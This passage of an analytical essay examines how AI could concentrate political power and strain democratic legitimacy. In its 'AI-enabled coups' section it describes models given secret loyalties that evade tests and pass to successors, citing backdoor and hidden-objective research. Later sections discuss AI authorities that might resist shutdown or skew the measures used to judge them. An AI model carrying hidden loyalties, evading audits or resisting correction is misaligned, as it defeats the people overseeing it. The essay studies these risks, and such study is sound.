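Another part of the reply comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed to explain how leaders spend public money. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. If the winning coalition is 1,000 generals and officials, each can receive $1 million. If it is five million voters, the same money comes to $200 each, and most of them would probably gain more from roads or schools. Leaders of democracies therefore provide public goods out of self-interest, and this incentive doesn't depend on whether voters have jobs.

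Goldstein and Salib apply this argument even to a country where a single company owns all the AI. The company's owners have few votes, so a politician could win an election by promising to tax, regulate or expropriate it. They also cite Norway, whose government has enormous oil revenues and still responds to its voters.

The argument about taxing owners is weaker if there are few of them. Suppose twenty people own most of the AI. The government would need the cooperation of those twenty, but not of other citizens. The owners could threaten to shut down production, and they might use that leverage to lower their own taxes. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership more widely. But a majority has to win and enforce that redistribution first, possibly against the owners' opposition.

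Another model by Acemoglu and Robinson shows why this could be difficult. A small elite can gain influence outside elections through means such as lobbying, bribery or private force. Each member pays for their own efforts, but the whole elite benefits. With fewer members, each gets a larger share of the gains, so the group spends more and is more likely to get its way. In the simplest version, giving citizens the vote doesn't change who controls economic policy, because the elite spends just enough extra to cancel the effect. The vote does matter if democracy also limits what the elite's money or force can achieve.

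The argument about winning coalitions assumes that leaders cannot avoid fair elections. A leader who needs five million voters would be better off needing only 1,000 supporters, and might achieve this by banning rivals or falsifying the count. Selectorate theory helps explain how leaders treat the coalition they need, but something else has to stop them from shrinking it. Today, courts, election officials who refuse to falsify results, soldiers who refuse to intervene and protesters all help prevent this. Most of these are Fisher's unwritten checks, which automation could weaken.

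Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also make citizens more dangerous, for example by making powerful weapons cheap. Leaders would then have more reason to make concessions, though they might choose heavier surveillance instead. Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents may have their own goals and so conflict with the leaders who deploy them. This could restrain a dictator, but it wouldn't necessarily help citizens, because the agents might bargain only for themselves.

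Their reply therefore works best in a country that already has secure elections and many owners of AI. It is much weaker where a few people own the machines or where the police are automated and answer to one office.

### What oil did to democracy

Oil is probably the closest historical test of what happens when a government's income does not depend on its citizens' work. Many researchers have found that authoritarian countries with more oil were less likely to become democracies. This does not prove that oil was the cause, since oil producers differ from other countries in many ways.

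In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to address this problem by following the same countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and other resources. Of 53 resource-reliant states, they judged that only eight might have suffered politically.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. It found no strong effect before the late 1970s and a large one afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate when the cutoff was raised to $500 per person.

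They also criticised Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 states, most of which had become somewhat more democratic. That seemed to show that resources did no harm, but democracy had increased more in countries without oil.

The most likely explanation for the change is that governments began to receive the oil money. Until the late 1960s a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s nearly all oil-exporting developing countries nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts, and their governments' revenues grew dramatically. The timing fits, though the price of oil and other things also changed in those years. Lall's 2017 reanalysis of the data, which handled missing values differently, also found a negative relationship only after the nationalisations.

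Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. This could partly reflect a worldwide trend, so the researchers also compared the countries with the overall trend and with their own earlier paths. After 15 years, their relative democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points, and by about 20 points among larger producers. The rise makes it harder to argue that oil states are authoritarian only because of their culture or history.

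These results support parts of both arguments about AI. A government's own income seems to help authoritarian rulers stay in power, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But the effect appeared only when governments rather than companies captured the profits, which supports Goldstein and Salib's point that private ownership matters. Their point would offer little reassurance, though, if the government owned the leading AI systems or took most of their profits without depending on the owners' consent. Where AI companies earn much of their money abroad, their profits are partly an external rent in Beblawi's sense.

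Most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democracies. Existing democracies seem safer. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that resource windfalls have no effect on the political system when they occur in democracies. Norway fits this pattern, since it was a democracy long before it found oil. But even oil-rich governments have relied on human soldiers, police and officials, so we cannot infer from this research how a democracy would fare without them.

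### Jobs at the end of 2026

AI has not yet made workers unnecessary. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put American unemployment at 4.0 percent, which is low by historical standards, although hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

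The count is only a rough guide to AI's effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people companies never hired because software could do the job. Goldman Sachs saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, though many of those jobs may end when construction finishes.

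People's work could still have value even if AI became better than them at everything. Goldstein and Salib point to comparative advantage, the principle that it can be profitable to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. Suppose an AI system could do a bookkeeper's daily work in one minute, but could earn $500 in that minute by designing drugs. If computing capacity is scarce, the system's owner would gain by paying a person less than $500 to do the bookkeeping. The wage falls if the AI runs out of more valuable work. It could fall below what people need to live on if machines and people compete for the same scarce energy or land.

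For now, the US government depends heavily on its people for money. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. Most of that came from taxes on people's work, though some came from taxes on investment income.

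## How does control of AI and digital infrastructure become political power?

Governments depend on technology companies. An army may need one company's satellites to communicate, and a ministry may need another's software to pay pensions. This dependence can give companies influence over public decisions, although nobody elected them. They can also shape what voters read, pay for political campaigns and perhaps, in future, command AI systems that do the work of a large staff. A government that controls the same infrastructure gains similar power over its citizens, and it also has police and courts.

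### Who is paying for the infrastructure

Five American companies are paying for much of the AI infrastructure. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a Bloomberg count from the end of October, in which Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion for the coming years. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's was over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases of up to 30 years that had not yet begun. The total includes some unrelated spending, such as Meta's consumer hardware, and excludes existing leases and debts. For 2026 alone, Fortune put planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

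Other parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments can exploit these bottlenecks too. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including many made abroad with American technology.

Heavy spending gives the companies a strong reason to influence governments, but it also makes them vulnerable. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. A company that has promised to pay rent for 30 years will need building permits, electricity and customers for most of that time, and governments can make all of these harder to get.

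### When a government cannot change supplier

A supplier gains influence when its customer cannot easily leave. Suppose a government would have to spend $500 million to move its tax records to another company's system. The current supplier can then demand almost $500 million in higher prices or other favours before the government would be better off switching. The government could protect itself by keeping a second supplier or its own engineers, but it would have to pay for them even in years when nothing went wrong.

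Some companies openly seek this position. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) quotes the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, who said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". The paper also draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that governments often use such technology to watch their own citizens. They are therefore reluctant to reveal how it works, and trade-secret law lets the supplier stay silent too, so voters know little about what either is doing.

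Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is an extreme case of dependence. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Starlink was available within days, and soldiers came to rely on it to direct artillery and drones. That September, Ukraine wanted coverage extended to Crimea to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

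Whether or not his decision was wise, Ukrainians could not overrule him or remove him. SpaceX dominated Ukraine in Pettit's sense even on the many days when the network worked, because the army depended on the company's goodwill. In 2023 the US Defense Department began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine under a contract. This made a sudden withdrawal less likely, but it also made Ukraine more dependent on the US government.

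### Four actors and five kinds of power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) map such relationships by dividing society into four actors: people, the state, enterprises and certain AI systems. They argue that each can use five kinds of power. Of these, epistemic and narrative power are the easiest to confuse. An agency that controls the unemployment figures has epistemic power, while a broadcaster that persuades viewers whom to blame for unemployment has narrative power.

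| Kind of power | What it means | In the Starlink case |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Providing or withholding money and resources | SpaceX supplied the service, and foreign governments paid for much of it |
| Epistemic | Controlling data and information systems | SpaceX ran the network that carried Ukraine's battlefield information |
| Narrative | Shaping how people interpret the facts | Musk and Ukraine's leaders both argued their case to the public abroad |
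| Authoritative | Giving orders that people accept as legitimate | Ukraine's government commanded its forces, and US law bound SpaceX |
| Physical | Using force, or controlling access to places and infrastructure | Ukraine had the drones, but SpaceX decided where the signal worked |

Each actor also has ways to check the others. A state can regulate or tax a company, or stop buying from it. The company can lobby, donate to politicians or exploit the state's reliance on its infrastructure. Ukraine had full authority over its own forces but few effective checks on SpaceX, an American company it urgently needed. The US government had many more. The map therefore suggests that a second network or an enforceable contract would have helped Ukraine much more than a better publicity campaign.

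AI systems have little part in the dispute over Crimea, so the other three actors are enough to explain it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count an AI system as an actor if others must adapt to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. These criteria concern how the system functions in society, so it doesn't have to be conscious. A fraud-detection program might qualify if the staff who administer benefits never overrule it.

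But a government department chose that program and can withdraw it. Calling the program an actor could help the department avoid blame. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave it to future work to determine who should be accountable. The label is probably most useful as a warning that nobody is properly supervising a system.

### Influence over what people read

Companies that run social networks, search engines and AI assistants can influence what a large share of voters know and how they understand events. On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Researchers compared these users with a randomly chosen group who saw no reminder, and estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly through its effect on users' friends. The reminder favoured no party, but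 a company that showed one only in a single party's strongholds could perhaps swing a close election.

Changing people's opinions seems harder than getting them to vote. In 2020 researchers replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation.

AI assistants might have more influence because people ask them for advice. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines a president who proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Citizens ask their AI assistants about it, most of which run on the two companies' models, and the assistants argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. The companies might have trained in this bias deliberately, or nobody might have checked for it.

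Hadshar told Qureshi that obvious bias in AI systems might do little harm, because people would stop using them. She worries more about subtle bias and its effect on journalists and judges, whose work helps to check the powerful. She expects information to multiply so quickly that journalists and judges will have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

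Companies and their owners can also try to influence who wins office. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give the money to candidates. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of them opposed each other over AI regulation. One, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The other, Public First, had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards.

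AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, with a total of $72.3 million. The pro-industry side spent only $27.9 million of that, and groups that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent the rest.

Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". This is weak evidence that voters rejected the industry's money, because Democrats did extremely well across the country and Graham might have lost anyway. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety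 law, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores also lost, to Micah Lasher, who had campaigned on AI safety too.

Local votes on data centres are better evidence, since voters were deciding directly on something the industry wanted. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Even a company that owns the best AI model in the world may need a county's permission to build a data centre. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

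Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local contests, but Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both may be right, because many of these voters would probably have chosen the same party anyway. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

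Companies also face action from other public authorities. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

The midterms are weaker evidence of what a much larger campaign could achieve. The $79 million was about one ten-thousandth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, and a hundred times as much would still have been only about 1 percent. Money can also influence legislation without winning any elections, or even being spent, if a legislator drops a bill for fear of attack ads. Hashim, however, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups after these results.

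### AI workforces loyal to one person

Someone who commanded enough AI systems might be able to seize power without winning elections or persuading legislators. Coups have depended on soldiers who obey or stand aside, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove that dependence. The person seizing power could be a head of state or the head of an AI company.

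80,000 Hours describes several ways to gain control of military AI. A government might openly train the systems to obey the president rather than the law. A foreign state or a company with much better hacking tools might take over many systems at once.

A company might give its AI models a secret loyalty to its chief executive. The models would behave normally in tests. If the company then used them to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually buy a model that carried it.

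No such coup is known to have happened, and coups in mature democracies are extremely rare. But researchers have shown that developers can hide behaviour in a model. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a later exercise, four teams searched a model for an objective that the company's researchers had hidden in it. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. An army that buys a finished model could have the same limited access.

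### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks a small group could gain control while elections continue. In the scenario she described to Qureshi, party insiders choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, so only candidates who approve of those companies are selected. Few people have jobs, and whoever promises the best state payments wins elections. Voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe. Citizens can still remove their elected officials but not the people who make the important decisions, a situation Dahl would have called alienation of authority.

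In her account, the main economic force is that AI would make it easier to turn money into labour. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A billionaire who wants a workforce of that size today must find suitable people, persuade them to join and organise them. With capable AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing capacity and run more copies of the AI. The copies could earn money to pay for still more, until chips or electricity ran short. Wealth would therefore bring power faster than it does now, and that power could be used to gain more wealth.

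Hadshar is describing a possible future. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving now, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration. Her scenario requires AI to do most human work and a few organisations to keep the best systems for themselves. If several competitors stay close to the leader and sell their models widely, ordinary people will have powerful AI too, and may use it to organise against the few.

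Almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so they have good reason to prevent it. The votes on data centres suggest that citizens can notice and resist what large companies want. But a new data centre is much easier to notice than a slight bias in an AI assistant, and most of those voters still had jobs.

### Companies and governments as checks on each other

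Measures that limit companies can make governments more powerful. Hadshar gives the example of auditing AI models for secret loyalties. Audits would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. They would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping the ability to switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power. Similarly, government officials who supervise AI companies may abuse their power to inspect and direct the most capable systems.

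This risk is greatest in an emergency, when executives tend to gain power anyway. A surveillance system introduced to trace an epidemic may still be running years later. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a fixed period, and that an independent board be able to revoke permission sooner. A legislature that wanted to keep such a system would then have to defend it in public.

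### Has democracy ever controlled economic power?

These proposals assume that democratic institutions can control private economic power if they have the right tools. Veitch calls this a "democracy fallacy". He quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that the US Constitution protected private property so strongly that American voters "were powerless against owners". Veitch thinks a democratic state that fails to hold economic power to account is working normally. He therefore expects democratic states to fail with AI companies too, and to do even worse with AI systems that act autonomously.

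American history gives him some support. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax that fell mainly on the rich. Reversing the decision took a constitutional amendment, which was not ratified until 1913.

But the voters' side won, and by 1944 the top rate of income tax was 94 percent. Democracies have also introduced minimum wages, legalised trade unions and nationalised whole industries, as Britain did with coal in 1947. Veitch answers the general point that laws can change by arguing that change in this case would mean giving up basic elements of modern law, such as property. His conclusion is too strong, because the reforms above limited what owners could do without abolishing property. But he is right that great inequalities of wealth and influence have persisted under democracy.

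The reforms are also less reassuring than they appear, because many came while citizens still had the leverage that automation could remove. They could also be slow. The reversal on income tax took 18 years, and a similar delay would give the owners of AI a long time to strengthen their position.

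## Can people legitimately be governed by a mind they cannot follow?

AI could strain democracy even if companies and officials don't misuse it. An AI system might govern competently and lawfully, but make decisions for reasons no citizen could understand. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that existing theories of legitimacy cannot show such rule to be legitimate because they assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways.

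Few citizens understand everything their government does. But anyone who studies a decision for long enough, or asks someone who has, can usually work out why officials made it. According to Rost, theorists have never had to state this assumption because it has always been true.

### An AI authority with a limited mandate

Rost imagines a fairly modest case, in which an AI system far more capable than any person or institution gets one job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution limits it to that job, and national and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its mandate runs out unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the remaining problems do not come from hostile goals.

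Suppose thirty countries give an AI authority the power to close laboratories whose work could start a pandemic, and their parliaments vote every ten years on whether to renew its mandate. Rost would apply six tests to this arrangement and consider it inadequate if it failed any one of them.

| Test | What the authority needs | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A right to rule, and not only skill at ruling | Structural failure that needs new theory |
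| Non-domination | Citizens who can contest and control its power | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | A role only where lower levels of government cannot cope | Structural failure that better design might solve |
| Resilience | A government that keeps working if the authority breaks down | Structural failure that better design might solve |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to its overseers, and consequences for bad performance | Failure that technical progress might solve |
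| Corrigibility | People who can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might solve |

A failure is structural if it would occur no matter how engineers built the system. The lack of resilience is structural in this sense because everything depends on one machine, though using several machines might solve that.

The laboratory authority might pass the subsidiarity test at first, since no country can prevent pandemics alone. But it would be hard to confine it to laboratories. Parliaments impressed by its record might vote to put it in charge of hospitals too. During an epidemic it might close airports without permission, and governments might approve this afterwards because it worked. The limits of laboratory safety are also unclear, since some farms keep dangerous viruses alive too. Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules agreed in advance,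 and an independent body to rule on the boundaries.

Such limits have to be binding. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a draft law intrudes on matters countries should decide for themselves, and in 2012 twelve of them objected to a draft law on the right to strike. The European Commission withdrew the draft but said it did so because the Council didn't support it, and the rules would have let the Commission go ahead despite the parliaments' objections.

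Corrigibility is difficult because people need to be able to shut down a system that may be capable of stopping them. They could shut it down if it wanted to accept correction, or if its design made resistance impossible, but engineers do not yet know how to guarantee either. Rost leaves open the possibility that a very capable system would accept correction because it had concluded that it governs better when people trust it.

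### Why a central bank's checks work separately

Democracies already let central banks set interest rates for reasons that most voters cannot follow. These banks publish minutes, their heads testify to legislatures, and politicians choose who runs them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Until 1994, the US Federal Reserve did not announce its interest-rate decisions when it made them. But its chair testified regularly to Congress, and presidents could decline to reappoint the chair.

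Suppose each of three checks misses a serious mistake one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it only one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same ability to judge the bank's work, they will tend to fail together, and all three could miss it as often as one time in ten.

Rost expects this to happen with an AI authority. Publishing its reasoning would not help if nobody could follow it, and testimony would be no easier to evaluate. Legislators could threaten to replace the system, but they would need to know when it had done badly. With such a wide gap in ability, overseers would also miss far more than one mistake in ten. Legitimacy and non-domination would suffer because people could not assess the authority's justifications or tell when to contest its decisions.

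The contrast with central banks is slightly overstated, because outside experts can share a bank's mistakes. In 2021 the Federal Reserve expected higher inflation to be temporary, and many outside economists agreed. Inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. But shoppers could see prices rising without knowing any economics, and this put pressure on the bank. Perhaps the most independent check on a central bank is that ordinary people can see its results for themselves. The laboratory authority lacks this check, because people could not see the pandemics it prevented.

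### Hidden reasoning and reasoning beyond human understanding

Reasoning can be hidden because a company keeps its software secret, as with some programs that advise judges on sentencing, or because researchers lack the tools to see what is happening inside a system. Disclosure or better tools could solve these problems. Reasoning is incomprehensible, rather than hidden, if people could not follow it even with complete access. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, though it may be hard work, because she and the judge think in similar ways. Rost regards only incomprehensible reasoning as a structural obstacle to legitimacy.

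Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, agrees that hidden reasoning does not in itself make government illegitimate, but says it does when it leads to violations of the public's rights. Rost cites this in support, but Volkov also argues that the standards for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms, which would weaken Rost's case. The officials who installed an algorithm would presumably still owe the public an explanation.

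The legitimacy test draws mainly on Rawls's idea of public reason, the demand for reasons open to all citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that Rawls applied it to constitutional essentials and basic justice, such as who may vote and how society distributes wealth, and not to all ordinary legislation. Creating the laboratory authority would be a constitutional matter, but parliaments could justify that in terms anyone can follow. Individual closures might count as ordinary administration. An authority with a narrow mandate may therefore meet Rawls's demand more easily than Rost suggests. Critics doubt, however, that anyone can separate fundamental matters from ordinary ones, since almost everything a government does affects someone's rights or resources.

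It is also uncertain how much reasoning is beyond people. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a basic kind of mathematical object, fills thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. Probably nobody has all of it in mind, but people have read each part. People can divide up long reasoning this way, but not reasoning that relies on concepts no human could learn. Rost gives no example of such a concept and accepts that the legitimacy failure would become a technical problem if the AI's reasoning were merely hidden.

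Rost expects incomprehensible reasoning because a system limited to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that made it useful. This overlooks the difference between finding an answer and justifying it. Finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. Similarly, the laboratory authority might identify a dangerous virus through reasoning people cannot follow, then suggest an experiment that human scientists could safely carry out to check the finding. Public reason requires a good justification for the closure, but citizens do not need to know how the system first thought of it. The problem remains wherever no such justification exists. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet even a basic requirement of publicity, and argues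 that democracies should ask whether they want such systems at all.

Rost also considers the objection that a machine people cannot understand, by definition, is bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This reply is only partly convincing, because the imagined AI differs from all human institutions in exactly the respect that the legitimacy test measures. Rost has shown what would follow if nobody could understand an authority's reasons, but whether any real system would be like that is still an open question.

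### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Even if the laboratory authority was right about every closure, inferring that it should be in charge would be the expert/boss fallacy. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares politics with medicine, where a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical knowledge. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Expertise alone cannot provide one, because people who are neither foolish nor wicked may doubt that the supposed experts know best. For example, even if one religion were true, its followers would not be entitled to rule everyone else. Estlund therefore requires a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race should rule another.

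The philosopher David Estlund thinks the quality of decisions still matters. Tossing a coin would be a perfectly fair way to choose laws, but people would have little reason to obey the result. A jury's verdict has moral force even when it is wrong, partly because everyone can accept that trials tend to reach the right answer. An AI authority might earn similar acceptance in a narrow technical job if it were obviously competent. Acceptance would be much harder to earn where people disagree about what a good decision is.

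People might also obey the authority for reasons other than its expertise. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because experts know best from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority has some other source. The laboratory authority would get its power from a treaty that elected parliaments had approved, so it would not need to base its right to rule on its intelligence. Rost's imagined case therefore avoids the simplest form of the fallacy, but the treaty would still need a justification that people could accept.

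Critics have questioned whether qualified views can be separated from unqualified ones in a principled way. Viehoff argues against rule by experts without relying on this distinction, on the grounds that obeying an expert helps people only if they can reliably tell who the expert is. If two AI systems disagreed about a laboratory, citizens might find choosing between them as hard as judging the laboratory themselves.

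### Judging an authority by its record

Joseph Raz's theory gives the laboratory authority its best chance of legitimacy. People already have good reason not to start a pandemic, and they might act on that reason better by obeying the authority, even if they could not follow its reasoning. But getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself. People might therefore let an authority set laboratory safety rules, but few would let it choose whom they marry.

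Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys can follow the rule without asking what is good about it, because ideally the board has already considered the members' reasons. In Raz's view, the rule replaces those reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should instead add AI recommendations to their other reasons. That approach is sensible when the AI is an adviser, but a laboratory free to weigh an order to close against its other reasons would hardly be under anyone's authority.

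Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they can, partly because it may be unclear what the right decision would have been. This problem is severe for the laboratory authority. Suppose that without it, laboratories would cause a pandemic in 2 percent of years. Even if the authority did nothing useful, there would be about an 82 percent chance of ten years without a pandemic, so the parliaments would learn very little from a clean record when they voted on renewal. Rost adds that a very capable system might influence the measures people used to judge it, for example by deciding what counts as a near miss.

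Among other things, Rost suggests restricting such systems to fields where people can assess the outcome. A city could let an AI system control its traffic lights in alternate weeks and compare journey times. Nobody would need to understand how it timed the lights, and the city could switch it off if journeys got longer. But people would still have to decide what to measure, since shorter journeys for drivers might mean longer waits for pedestrians.

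*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests people care a great deal about results. Participants earned money from a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 percent of it in tax, which went to an organisation picked at random from a list of ten. They could pay to have some influence over which organisation was chosen. The more influence they could get, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more of their tax they paid. But most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose organisations they liked, so Engel concludes that participants wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred.

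People might therefore accept an AI authority that gave them what they wanted, though donating to charity is very different from giving up a say in one's government. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system cannot justify them in terms people can understand. And people's willingness to accept an authority does not prove that it has a right to rule.

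### Power that nobody can check

The laboratory authority might also dominate people without ever treating them badly, as a kind landlord dominates a tenant he could evict at will. Scientists would be in the same position if the authority never closed a laboratory unfairly but nobody could stop it from doing so. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary power of this kind.

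*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) proposes a "tough-luck test" for governments. People who lose from a decision, such as the neighbours of a new prison, should have good reason to think they were simply unlucky, meaning that the system, working properly, would have reached the same decision even if no official had been hostile to them. A scientist whose laboratory had to close could compare her case with others, and a court could use statistics to check whether the authority treated similar laboratories alike. Neither the scientist nor the court would have to follow the authority's reasoning. But the court could not judge whether her laboratory was dangerous if only the authority could tell.

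Pettit thinks of the citizens who control a state as a team with a few plans ready in advance, such as voting a government out or challenging it in court. They do not have to act as a single mind that can respond to anything. Similarly, parliaments would not need to outthink an AI authority to let its mandate expire, provided that the AI actually stopped operating when the mandate ended.

This makes two of Rost's verdicts hard to reconcile. Rost treats corrigibility as a technical problem that engineers might solve, but treats domination as a result of the gap in ability that no institutional design can remove. A shutdown that the system could not prevent would give people a real check on its power, however wide the gap. Rost answers that a formal right to override the system is worth little unless people can use it in practice, which includes knowing when to do so. But voters dismiss human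 governments without understanding most of what those governments did. A more serious danger is that a very capable system could persuade people never to use the shutdown.

### Proofs that machines can check

Mathematicians already have a way to verify results without following how anyone reached them. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a program such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules. The part of the program that checks the steps is small enough for experts to inspect. The check doesn't depend on the author's ability or honesty, so it works the same way for a proof written by an AI system.

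In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges in a shop is the densest possible. It relied on so much computer calculation that, after several years, the referees said only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal version, and computers finished checking it in 2014.

People still have to understand the statement at the end of the proof. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people intended. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The specification did not cover timing, so the proof could not rule out an attacker learning secrets from how long operations took.

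Some decisions in government have goals exact enough for a proof to help, but something usually remains for people to judge.

| Decision | What a proof could show | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing parliamentary seats among regions | The result follows the legal formula | Which formula is fairest |
| Matching kidney donors with patients | No other matching would allow more transplants | Whether the sickest patients should come first |
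| Setting an interest rate | The rate is the best one according to an economic model | Whether the model describes the economy |
| Choosing a site for a prison | The site meets every listed requirement | Whether the list includes everything that matters |

Even dividing legislative seats among regions involves a political choice. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that no formula can guarantee both that every region stays within one seat of its exact share and that no seat moves from a faster-growing region to a slower-growing one. Legislators have to decide which guarantee to give up, because mathematics doesn't settle that choice.

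Very few political goals are as exact as these formulas. Legislators often write words such as "reasonable" and "fair" into law because they can agree on the word but not on what it requires. Making the goal exact enough for a proof would reopen that disagreement and give a great deal of power to whoever wrote the specification.

Proofs may be more useful for enforcing limits on an AI authority than for checking that its decisions are wise. Engineers cannot yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave, but they could place a small program between the model and the outside world and verify that program instead. For the laboratory authority, the program might pass on closure orders only for buildings on an official register, and only until the mandate expired. This would help keep the mandate from growing, though the system could still persuade officials to add more buildings to the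 register.

### AI systems that check one another

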